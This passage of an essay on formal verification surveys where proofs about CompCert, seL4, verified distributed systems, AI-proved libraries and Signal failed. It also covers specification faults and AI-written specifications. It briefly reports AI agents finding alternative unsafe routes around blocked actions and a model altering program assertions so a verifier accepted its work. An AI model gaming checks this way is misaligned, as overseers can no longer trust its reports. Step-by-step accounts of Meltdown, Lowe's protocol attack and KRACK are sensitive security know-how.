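CompCert was no exception at first. The first mistranslation they found in it involved this comparison:

```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

CompCert compiled the C expression `-1 <= (1 && x)` incorrectly. In C, `1 && x` is 0 if x is 0, and 1 otherwise. Since −1 is smaller than either, the comparison is true and the result should be 1. CompCert treated both sides as unsigned numbers, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295, so the result was 0. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which had not been proved correct. Leroy responded by extending the proof to cover C's rules for converting between types of number.

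Two other bugs came from the model of the processor. CompCert produced an instruction that moved a memory pointer by −44,432, but that PowerPC instruction has room only for numbers down to −32,768. The formal description of the PowerPC omitted this limit, on the assumption that the assembler would catch out-of-range numbers. The assembler did, so the programmer got an error message instead of a faulty program. The model in the binary search proof lacked the same kind of limit.

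Csmith found no mistranslations in the part of CompCert that the proof covered, which includes the passes that optimise the code. Yang and colleagues found bugs in the optimisation passes of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only one in which Csmith could find no mistranslations at all, after about six years of processor time spent looking.

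The comparison isn't quite even, because CompCert is smaller than GCC or LLVM and performs fewer optimisations, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. But GCC and LLVM had far more users to find and report their bugs, and Csmith still found hundreds.

### Verified protocols and the code around them

In a distributed system, several computers work together over a network and have to stay consistent even when some crash or messages go missing. Protocols for this are notoriously hard to get right because computers can fail and messages can arrive in so many different orders. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs.

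Researchers at the University of Washington developed Verdi and used it to verify Raft, a protocol that keeps identical copies of a list of commands on several servers. They proved that the system is linearizable, which means that clients get the same answers as if a single machine had carried out their commands one at a time. They also proved state machine safety, which means that no two servers ever carry out different commands at the same place in the list. According to lecture slides from the university, the linearizability proof is about 5,000 lines long and the state machine safety proof is 30,000. In the slides' comparison with etcd, a similar program without a proof, the verified system was about 10% slower, and etcd had had linearizability bugs.

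A proved protocol cannot send a packet or write to a disk by itself. In Verdi, a thin layer of ordinary code called a shim does both. The slides list the trusted base as the shim, the proof checker, the operating system, and OCaml, the language into which the proof checker translates the protocol.

Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested the code of the three systems and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, and others gave clients wrong answers. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice, but Chapar sent its messages by a method that can duplicate them. A duplicate could make the stored data inconsistent. In Verdi, a server that crashed while writing its log to disk could leave an incomplete entry, then crash again when it restarted and tried to read the log.

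One of IronFleet's faults undermined the proof itself. If the program that searched for proofs crashed, the tool that ran it could report that verification had succeeded, so an engineer could have received a certificate for unverified code. The first of the five conditions failed here, even though the logic was sound.

A few of the bugs were in the specifications. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, gives the example of a specification that leaves unclear whether the system may carry out a request more than once.

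Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified systems' protocols and found none. They also studied known bugs in distributed systems without proofs, and those systems did have protocol bugs. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, pointed out that the verified protocols had no known bugs because an earlier message had quoted only the study's negative findings.

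Jones (2017), replying to Faria, thought this was the wrong comparison. A verified system takes an enormous amount of work, so it should be compared with a system whose developers spent the same resources on other ways of finding bugs. The objection is fair, and the paper does not answer it. The Csmith results answer it only in part, since they show how CompCert did against compilers with large development teams but not what Leroy could have achieved by spending his years on testing. The objection matters a lot when deciding whether to pay for a proof, but less when deciding whether to believe one.

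### seL4 and the processor underneath it

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. The main theorem, completed in 2009, has the same form as CompCert's: everything the C code can do is something that the specification allows. It rules out many common faults, such as the kernel writing past the end of a block of memory. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the cost as 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof and roughly half a working day for each line of code.

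The developers later proved that secrets do not leak. They disclosed that the proof leaves out timing and assumes that the processor behaves as the model describes.

In January 2018 researchers announced two attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, that exploit the way modern processors save time. A processor doesn't wait for each instruction to finish before it starts the next. It works ahead, and if it turns out that it should not have carried out some of the instructions, it discards their results. Meltdown worked on most Intel processors of the time, in these steps:

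1. The attacker's program tries to read a byte of the kernel's memory, which it has no permission to read.
2. The processor fetches the byte and starts on the next instructions before it acts on the failed permission check.
3. One of those instructions uses the byte, a number from 0 to 255, to choose one of 256 places in the attacker's own memory, and reads from that place. This copies the contents into the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor.
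4. The processor acts on the permission check and discards the results, but it leaves the cache as it is.
5. The attacker's program measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. The one that is fast is already in the cache, and its number is the secret byte.

An attacker could repeat this to read the kernel's memory at up to about 500 kilobytes a second. In a Spectre attack, the attacker instead trains the processor to guess wrongly which way another program will branch. The processor then runs some of that program's own instructions when it shouldn't, and these leave traces of the program's secrets in the cache.

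Neither Meltdown nor Spectre contradicts a theorem about seL4. The main theorem covers what the kernel does to memory and registers, which the processor restores when it discards instructions it ran too early. Both attacks recover secrets from the cache by measuring timing, which the theorem about secrets does not cover. Yet on a vulnerable Intel processor, an unprivileged program could have used Meltdown to read kernel memory. The seL4 developers added an option that stops Meltdown by keeping most of the kernel's data out of reach while an ordinary program is running. Spectre has no single fix like this, because the instructions that leak the secret belong to the program under attack.

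The second of the five conditions failed. The developers' warning about timing was of limited help because nobody knew how much information could escape that way. Researchers had mostly used timing to recover small secrets, such as cryptographic keys. Someone who read the list of assumptions in 2015 could reasonably have decided that timing was a minor worry, but that judgement would have been badly wrong.

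The group has since worked on what it calls time protection, in which the kernel clears or divides up the caches whenever it switches between programs. This requires a processor that lets the kernel clear everything one program might use to signal to another. The group found that commercial processors often did not allow this, and better proofs about the kernel cannot fix that.

### Proofs about 123 existing libraries

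When a proof took half a day per line of code, few programs were worth proving correct. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann argued that AI would change this, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof a language model makes up. He wrote that he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

Ten months later, Anthropic and a company called Theorem published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). They started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests continuously on open-source software. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes an input to the library being tested. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into specifications by replacing "none of the inputs we tried causes a crash" with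 "no input causes a crash".

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a theorem that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. The theorem is that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try more than a tiny fraction of them.

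The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the work. A program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude worked from the compiled programs, so the theorems do not depend on the compiler being correct. A compiler error of the kind Csmith found in GCC would be in the machine code, so the proof would have to account for it.

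Some of the proofs could not succeed at first because the programs had bugs that made them crash. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug made libexpat, a library that reads XML files, write past the end of a block of memory when given certain inputs. Faults like this often let an attacker take over a machine.

"Does not crash" is an easy specification to agree on, but it is weak because a library that returned the wrong answer every time would satisfy it. Anthropic and Theorem went further with zlib, a method of compressing data, and proved that the version in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the format. They could do this because the standard already existed and programmers had relied on it for decades.

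They also had Claude write an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. They then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and CPython, the standard version of Python. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest, around 850 programs, involved known edge cases. If the proof is right, these disagreements occur where the formal description differs from CPython, so the tests checked the description itself, which the proof could not do.

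These theorems are furthest from everyday use in their model of the machine. They concern programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set, and running on a model of Linux. OpenNET lists several risks that the proofs leave out, including programs that do several things at once, libraries linked only when a program starts, and hardware that malfunctions. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledged that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", the processor types in ordinary computers and phones, and link them to a different version of the standard C library. A user who installs one of the 123 libraries on a laptop is running a different program from the one the theorem describes. The proof is still good evidence about the laptop version, since both come from the same source code, but the user must again rely on some assumptions about the machine and the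 compiler.

### Moving the model closer to ordinary computers

The security firm Zellic and a partner, V12, were already working on this gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a program for x86 processors that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux computers. Before the programmer's own code begins, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many different instructions as the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used. One routine that glibc calls during startup compares two pieces of text. The simpler library does this in 14 instructions, but the version that glibc selected for the test machine has 316, including 45 jumps.

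The theorem covers every run of the program from the moment Linux starts it. Every run that reaches the programmer's code ends in a specified way. The theorem also allows a run to get stuck or crash while glibc is starting up, but it limits what the program can do in that case, such as what it can print. A program that always crashed during start-up could therefore satisfy much of the theorem.

Leip also lists its assumptions. The processor must match the one in the developers' test machine, Linux must grant the program's requests for memory, and nothing outside the program may interfere with it. These assumptions describe an ordinary computer much more closely than a RISC-V model does, and some are easy to check. For example, a user can look up which processor a machine has. But the more closely a model describes one machine, the fewer other machines the theorem covers, and a proof for the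 next processor may need new work.

In the 2026 post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, Kiran Gopinathan describes fuzzing a version of zlib that had been written and verified in Lean. He found a fault that let the program write past the end of a block of memory. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, which the proof assumed was correct. Any other program that relied on the same runtime code could have had the same problem, whether or not anyone had verified it.

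The second case was a dispute between two companies. On February 5, Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a firm that sells verified cryptography. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), Cryspen blocked its GitHub account, rejected its fixes and accused it of bad faith. A week later Cryspen published a long reply on the strengths and limits of formal verification. Cryspen's customers, like VIPER's buyers, were left unsure what had been proved. Even Keles, who is optimistic about verification, admits to not feeling very confident on hearing that a system is formally verified.

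### Signal and the assumption of perfect cryptography

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a group of AI agents that write proofs about software. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the main cryptographic protections in Signal, the messaging app, though some news reports gave figures of six million or more. Like Anthropic and Theorem, DeepMind worked at the level of machine instructions, where a coding error can undo the protection of a well-designed protocol.

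The verified harness was a small program built around some of Signal's code. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the harness covers setting up a session between two people and sending messages in it. It leaves out the rest of libsignal, the library that Signal's apps use. A theorem about the harness also cannot protect someone whose phone is running spyware that takes screenshots.

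People decided what the agents should prove. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that people needed to review only about 1% of the code base. If that figure refers to lines of Lean, they still needed to review 30,000 of three million lines, more than three times the length of the seL4 kernel.

DeepMind also tested whether the specification could catch real mistakes. In a separate copy of the code, its researchers put back two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed. Both times, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. No such proof would have been possible if the specification had been vacuous or too weak to exclude those bugs. This is a good test that other projects could copy, but it shows only that the specification rules out two known bugs.

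The proof assumes perfect cryptography, meaning that an attacker can intercept messages, change them or send them again, but cannot read an encrypted message without the key or forge a signature. Proofs about protocols often make this assumption because it separates whether the protocol's designers have used the encryption properly from whether anyone can break it, which is left for others to check. People mostly trust an encryption method from experience, because capable mathematicians have tried for years to break it and failed.

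On December 5, 2026, less than four weeks after DeepMind's announcement, the "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" reported that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected.

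The statement shows how the assumption could fail, though it is not evidence that Signal has a problem, since only a small group knows which algorithms are involved. If someone broke an algorithm that a verified protocol used, the theorem and its proof would still be correct, but an attacker could read the messages. The third condition would have failed, because the model would have underestimated attackers, who are part of the surroundings. The fifth is also involved, because the assumption would have stopped holding after the proof was finished. AI systems that are good at mathematics may make this happen more often.

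### What the failures have in common

| System | What people proved | What failed or could fail | Condition affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Compiled programs do only what the source allows | Unproved front end; a size limit missing from the processor model | System model |
| Chapar | Stored data stays consistent | The network could deliver a message twice | World model |
| IronFleet | The code follows its specification | A crash in the prover could count as success | Derivation |
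| seL4 | The code follows its specification; no leaks through modelled channels | Processors leaked secrets through timing | System model |
| zlib in Lean | The code follows its specification | Memory fault in Lean's runtime | System model |
| 239 entry points | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | No known failure; most users have other processors and libraries | System model |
| Signal harness | Main protections of one-to-one messaging | No known failure; somebody might break the cryptography | World model |

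Part of this pattern is true by definition. If a derivation is valid and the models are accurate, the proved part cannot violate its specification, so any violation has to come from somewhere else. The derivations and most of the models also turned out to be good enough. People searched CompCert and the three distributed systems for the kind of fault the proofs were supposed to rule out, and found none in the proved parts. So although Fetzer was right that a theorem cannot guarantee what a machine will do, these theorems predicted it very well.

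The pattern also makes testing easier, because engineers know where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built tests only for the places where verified code meets unverified code, and these could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. This approach would not have caught Meltdown, because the seL4 developers had not designed the processor, and no test of the kernel's own code would have revealed what the processor left in its cache.

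An AI system that acts among people would depend on many more things that its developers neither built nor fully understand, including the people themselves. Its specification would also be far harder to write than those in the table, most of which describe things programmers had already agreed on, such as what a C program means or whether a program has crashed.

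## Proofs that satisfy the wrong specification

Programmers broadly agree on what counts as a crash, so "no input causes a crash" was easy to turn into a specification. For most tasks, somebody has to write the specification from a wish that people express in ordinary language or have never fully put into words. If the specification is wrong, even a valid proof about an accurate model doesn't guarantee that the system will do what people wanted.

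No proof can rule out that a specification is wrong. Suppose a team doubts its specification S, so it writes a second one, T, that seems closer to what it wants, and proves that every system that meets S also meets T. But T could also be wrong. However many specifications the team adds, somebody must compare the last one with what the team wants. That comparison cannot be a step in a formal proof, because what the team wants is not a formal text. The extra specifications can still help, since people judge a short T more reliably than a long S.

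### Four faults

Most theorems about systems have the form "whenever the assumptions A hold, the system's behaviour meets the requirement R". Such a theorem can be true and still fail people in four ways:

1. A requirement is missing. R allows some behaviour that people would reject, along with behaviour they would accept.
2. An assumption about the setting is false. A does not hold where people use the system, so the theorem does not apply there.
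3. The theorem is vacuous. Nothing satisfies A, so the theorem holds whatever R is.
4. The requirement is harmful. In some situation, people would reject every behaviour that R allows.

A good programmer can make up for a missing requirement without noticing the gap, by writing a sensible program. Programmers can't make up for a harmful requirement this way, because a program has to violate the specification to behave well in the situation where the requirement does harm.

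Sorting is the standard example of a missing requirement. If the specification requires only that the final list be in ascending order, a program that replaces every entry with 0 meets it. The specification also has to require that the final list contain the same entries as the original, and early papers on program proving often left this out. Susan Gerhart, a computer scientist, made a similar mistake when she proved the correctness of a program for magic squares, which are grids of the numbers from 1 to N² whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum. Her specification required the equal sums but not the numbers from 1 to N², so a grid of zeros would have met it. She noticed only after hearing about a professor who had set the same exercise with the same omission and received a grid of zeros from a student.

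### Naur's text formatter

In 1969 Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, published a short program with an argument that it was correct. The program takes a text whose words are separated by blanks or new-line characters and rearranges it into lines. It must break lines only at a blank or new-line character, fit as much as possible on each line, and keep every line within a fixed length.

Naur's program collects the letters of a word in a buffer until it reads a blank or a new line, and then writes the word. If the text ends right after a letter, the last word stays in the buffer and the program never writes it. For example, if the text is "proofs can fail" with nothing after it, the program writes only "proofs can".

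Ralph London soon corrected a different error in the program and proved several properties of the corrected version, including that every word it writes appears in the right form on its line. He did not prove that the program writes every word, and it still left out the last one.

*On formalism in specifications* (2016), a summary of a 1985 paper by Bertrand Meyer, reports that John Goodenough and Gerhart found seven errors in Naur's program, some minor and some serious. They published these in a 1975 paper defending testing and partly blamed Naur's description of the task. The description leaves open, for instance, whether two blanks in a row end one word or two, and how the text ends.

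Goodenough and Gerhart therefore wrote a longer description, which went through several revisions. Meyer thought it was as careful as any specification in ordinary language, but he found six of his "seven sins" of specification in it. The description treats the input as a sequence of characters in one place and as a sequence of words in another, and it hardly explains what a line is. *CSE503*, a software engineering course at the University of Washington, still gives students this text and asks them to find as many problems as they can.

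Meyer's remedy was to write the specification in mathematics first and then derive a short English version from it. He argued that formal notation makes people answer questions they would otherwise not have asked, and this is true of questions such as what to do with an empty text. But a mathematician could formalise a rule perfectly without asking whether anyone wants it. Goodenough and Gerhart's rules, for example, reduce any gap between words to a single blank or new line, so a formatter that follows them runs all the paragraphs of a letter together.

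### An honest participant

A cryptographic protocol has to work while somebody is trying to defeat it, so its assumptions about people matter as much as its mathematics. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people on a network confirm each other's identity. Each person has a public key. Anyone can use it to encrypt a message, but only its owner can decrypt the result. Once Alice and Bob know each other's public keys, they exchange three messages:

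1. Alice picks a secret random number and sends it to Bob with her name, encrypted with Bob's key.
2. Bob picks a secret number of his own and sends both numbers to Alice, encrypted with Alice's key.
3. Alice sees her own number, which only Bob could have read, and sends Bob's number back to him, encrypted with his key.

When Bob receives his number, he concludes that he is talking to Alice, since only she could have read the second message. In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham published a logic for reasoning about such protocols and used it to prove that Alice and Bob end up sharing two secrets. The logic assumed that participants are honest and do not pass on secrets they receive.

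Gavin Lowe broke the protocol in 1995, 17 years after its publication, by dropping that assumption. In his attack Mallory is an ordinary user of the network, with a public key like everyone else's, and Alice has some reason to contact him:

1. Alice sends Mallory her number and name, encrypted with Mallory's key.
2. Mallory decrypts the message, encrypts it again with Bob's key and sends it to Bob, pretending to be Alice.
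3. Bob replies with both numbers, encrypted with Alice's key. Mallory cannot read the reply, but he forwards it to Alice.
4. Alice sees her own number and takes this for Mallory's answer. She sends Bob's number back, encrypted with Mallory's key.
5. Mallory decrypts it and sends it to Bob, encrypted with Bob's key.

Bob now believes he is talking to Alice, and Mallory knows both secrets. If Bob is a bank, Mallory can use them to ask for a transfer out of Alice's account.

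Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to the second message. Alice, who expects to see Mallory's name there, finds Bob's instead and stops. In 1996 Lowe also showed that FDR, a program that searches all the states of a model, finds the attack automatically once the model includes a dishonest user. The tools could have exposed the fault much sooner if somebody had questioned the assumption that users were honest. That assumption was reasonable for colleagues who shared a network in 1978, but it became less reasonable as more strangers joined networks.

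### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it and the access point already share a master key, usually derived from the password. They use it to agree on a fresh session key in four messages:

1. The access point sends the phone a random number.
2. The phone picks its own random number, computes the session key from both numbers and the master key, and sends its number back.
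3. The access point computes the same session key and sends a confirmation.
4. The phone confirms in turn, and then installs the key, which means that it starts encrypting data with it.

In 2005 Changhua He, John Mitchell and others at Stanford University proved that only a phone and a Wi-Fi access point know their session key, and that each is really talking to the other. Twelve years later Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the key reinstallation attack (KRACK), which let an attacker read traffic on protected networks without contradicting either proven property.

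The phone encrypts each packet by combining its text p with a string of bits k, the keystream, to give c = p ⊕ k. The operation ⊕ (XOR) works bit by bit, and applying it again with the same k recovers p. The phone computes k from the session key and a packet counter. The counter resets when the phone installs the key and increases with every packet, so that no keystream is used twice.

Because radio messages often get lost, the Wi-Fi standard has the access point send its third message again if the fourth does not arrive. An attacker can therefore block the fourth message and wait. The phone has already installed the key and sent some data. When the third message arrives again, the phone installs the same key a second time and resets the counter, so it encrypts new packets with keystreams it has already used. If two packets p₁ and p₂ share a keystream, then

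c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂

and an attacker who can guess one of the two texts can work out the other. Some Linux and Android devices did even worse. They erased the key from memory after installing it, as a remark in the standard had suggested, and when the third message came again they installed a key consisting entirely of zeros.

The attacker never learns the original session key and never impersonates anyone, so the Stanford theorems remain true. The missing requirement was that a phone must never use the same keystream twice. The Stanford group could not have stated it in their model, which covered the exchange of messages but not the installation of the key. Missing requirements often accompany gaps in the model, because people seldom model a step if they have no requirement about it.

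### The Warsaw landing

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. An A320 stops partly by using spoilers, panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, and thrust reversers, which direct the engines' thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in the air. In 1991 a thrust reverser had opened on a Boeing 767 climbing over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died.

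The A320's software therefore kept both systems off until the aircraft was on the ground. No sensor measures "on the ground" directly, so the designers defined it using the measurements available. The spoilers could rise only if each of the two main landing-gear legs carried at least 6.3 tonnes or the wheels were turning at more than 72 knots (133 km/h). The reversers could deploy only if both legs carried that load.

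The crew expected a sudden change of wind, so they came in fast and with one wing low. The right leg touched the runway first and the left leg about nine seconds later, when the aircraft had used more than half of the runway. Until then, the left leg carried no load and the wheels slid over the water without spinning up. Neither of the software's conditions for deploying the spoilers and reversers was met, so it kept them off. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, hit an embankment and caught fire, and two of the 70 people on board died.

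The braking logic did what its specification required. Nobody had formally proved this, but a proof would have made no difference, because every program that met the specification would have kept the spoilers down for those nine seconds. The Polish investigators put most of the blame on the crew's decisions and named the design of the braking systems as a contributing factor.

The accident could also count as a case of a false assumption, that an aircraft on the runway always either puts weight on both landing gear legs or spins its wheels. The faults overlap in this way whenever designers replace what they care about with something they can measure. Correcting the assumption would not have settled what to require, because a lower threshold lets the spoilers rise sooner after an awkward landing but also makes it easier for them to rise while the aircraft is still airborne. Someone has to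 decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other.

### Specifications written by AI

Writing a specification takes an expert's time, and people increasingly give this job to AI models as well. In autoformalisation, an AI model translates informal statements or code into formal language. If one model writes the specification, the program and the proof, a checker confirms only that the three agree with each other.

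Tolmach and Klaus took their example of a vacuous theorem from *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models translate single steps of mathematical reasoning. The example is the false step from 3^x = 5 to 3^(x+2) = 51. Kimina, a model trained for such translation, made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false conclusion became provable. When Kimina was given the correct step, with 45 in place of 51, it made x a real number, and the assumption then holds for x ≈ 1.465. If it had also made x a real number in the false step, a prover could have refuted the statement.

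The test used 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had marked as error-free. A language model altered each step slightly to make it wrong. The systems under test then translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute the translations. If the translation of a wrong step was provable, the translator had failed, either by repairing the mistake or, like Kimina, by making the assumptions impossible to satisfy. Cornish and colleagues call this failure silent correction.

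All four specialised translators often fixed errors in the steps they were translating, and the one that handled correct steps best was also the most prone to it. This is probably because their developers had trained them to produce statements that Lean can prove, which rewards fixing an error as much as translating accurately. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less. The test can miss other mistakes, though. A translator that turned every correct step into "0 = 0" and every wrong one into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score.

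*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often translations of mathematical statements into Lean keep the original meaning when Lean accepts them as well formed. The study used 227 statements from university textbooks and counted a translation as faithful if two AI judges from different companies both gave it at least nine points out of ten. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and read Lean's error messages, produced a well-formed statement in 87.2% of cases but a faithful one in only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed that real translation errors accounted for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two rates.

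One of these errors came from a definition in Lean's library. The textbook states that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. The agent translated this almost word for word, but the library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every assumption but does not contain the identity, so the formal statement is false. The three human reviewers gave this translation scores of 10, 5 and 2.

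Lean's error messages account for much of the gap. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 well-formed statements, of which the judges accepted 45. With only the error messages added, it produced 203, of which the judges accepted 127. The messages made the model far more useful, but they also raised the number of well-formed statements with the wrong meaning from 9 to 76. When a model keeps revising a statement until the errors stop, it may change what the statement means.

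Newer models do much better on the same textbooks. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83% of each model's translations. It rejected 54 well-formed translations. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which was partly checking its own work, then reviewed these 54 and found errors in only four. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes, and some of the textbook statements were defective. The models may have seen these public textbooks in training, and nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, so the models' true error rates are unknown.

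Better translators also make an AI judge's warnings less informative. Let e be the share of well-formed translations that are wrong, f the share of faithful ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that point to a real error is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose f and m are both 10%. If 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of the rejections are justified. If only 1% are wrong, 8% of the rejections are justified, and a reviewer who has looked into a dozen false alarms may well stop checking them.

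### Specifications of programs and systems

Textbook mathematics is already precise, so translating it is easier than specifying most software. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The specifications were for Verus, a tool that verifies programs written in Rust. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a faithful specification for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so for between 51% and 58%, and often failed to specify problems that they could write a correct program for.

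They illustrate the possible mistakes with binary search. The task is to find the first position of a key in a sorted array, or to return −1 if the key is absent. With positions numbered from 0, a specification can go wrong in at least four ways:

| Mistake in the specification | Consequence |
|---|---|
| It requires each entry to be larger than the last | It excludes the valid array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
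| It does not require the array to be sorted | It admits the invalid array 3, 2, 3 |
| It does not allow the answer −1 | It rejects the right answer when the key is 24 |
| It allows any position that holds the key | It accepts position 3 for the key 20, when the first is position 1 |

A specification that excludes valid arrays is dangerous because the proof does not cover them, so a program can do anything when it receives one. The fault in the last row could make a search for a customer's earliest order return the wrong one. A specification that rejects a right answer usually does less harm, because the proof of a correct program then fails and somebody investigates.

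Language models also have trouble describing systems that already exist. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests whether they can model real software in TLA+, a language for describing distributed systems. People call such a description a specification, but in a proof it serves as the system model. The benchmark's developers report in SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* that they asked Claude to describe etcd's version of the Raft protocol. Claude's description passed every check they ran, but it was essentially the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper and had little to do with etcd's code.

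Across eleven systems, the leading models scored close to 100% on syntax. When the developers compared the models' descriptions with recordings of the real software running, the average score fell to about 46%. In ZooKeeper, for example, a server that receives a new vote from another server overwrites the old one. Claude Sonnet's description kept both votes, a common pattern in textbooks, so a proof based on it would have been about an election process that ZooKeeper doesn't use.

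Agents that can read the code and run tools do much better, and the developers' own agent, Specula, gets full marks both for matching the recordings and for satisfying the required properties. Full marks don't rule out errors, because the recordings cover only what the software did while being recorded. In one run, the recordings contained no example of one of the operations under test.

Greater general ability does not seem to automatically make a model's specifications more faithful. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that verifiers more often accept the specifications that stronger models write for C programs, but that these gains do not directly make the specifications more consistent with the requirements. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call specification the bottleneck in verifying what AI agents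 do. They cite a benchmark on which 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language kept the right meaning, though they rate the certainty of most of the evidence in the field as very low.

Missing requirements matter more when the system under control is an AI agent. Unlike an ordinary program, which does not search for gaps in its specification, an agent trying to finish a task may find them without intending harm. In one experiment described in the survey, the experimenters blocked 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly.

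A model may also change the specification it was meant to meet. *LiveFMBench* (2026) describes a case where a model altered the assertions in the program it was given, and the verifier accepted the result. Software that compares the final theorem with the original, as in Lean's strict procedure, catches this tampering, but it doesn't help if the model also wrote the original.

### Checking a specification

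People have to read the specification themselves, because only they can compare it with what they want, but their judgments are not very consistent. When three reviewers judged translations of a sample of the textbook statements, pairs of them agreed in 76% to 91% of cases. In another set, most reviewers passed two translations that Lean later confirmed to be wrong, one of which omitted an assumption the theorem needs. These were single statements of university mathematics, far shorter than an operating system's specification.

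Reviewers can also test a specification. One old method is to look for the shortest program that satisfies it. For the faulty sorting specification, that program writes zeros. Another is to check whether the proof uses every assumption. If a proof about sorted arrays never needs the array to be sorted, the requirement is probably too weak. A third is to put back known bugs and see whether the specification excludes them, as DeepMind's researchers did with two old bugs in Signal.

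Agarwal and colleagues turned specifications into programs that they could run on examples with known answers. These included "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's solutions, which exposed faults that the official tests had missed. An AI judge that only read the specifications overlooked 26% of the failures that the tests caught. The hacks worked so well because thousands of people had competed to find them on problems with agreed answers. A new kind of system has no such crowd of competitors and no agreed answers, and a specification of human values would have to be tested on cases where people disagree about the right answer.

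Vacuous theorems have a more complete remedy. Besides proving that R holds whenever A does, the prover must produce an example that satisfies A. Kimina's theorem would fail this check because no natural number x satisfies 3^x = 5. But an example shows only that the assumptions can hold in some case. Needham and Schroeder's protocol would have passed, since a network of honest users is possible. The faulty statement about matrices would also pass, since the zero matrix satisfies its assumptions.

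Two teams can also formalise the same wish separately and then try to prove their versions equivalent. If the versions differ, a prover may find a case that one allows and the other forbids, and the teams can ask which version is right. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted. The prover showed that 113 pairs were equivalent, including 67 whose versions were written differently, but could not settle the other 70.

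Agreement is weaker evidence when both versions come from AI models, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. It is also weaker when both teams start from the same document. Two teams working from the Wi-Fi standard could easily have described the four messages the same way and both left out the installation of the key. A second team would have been more likely to notice the gap if it had ignored the handshake and started from what users wanted, which was to stop anyone nearby from reading their traffic.

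## What a theorem stating that an AI is aligned would have to say

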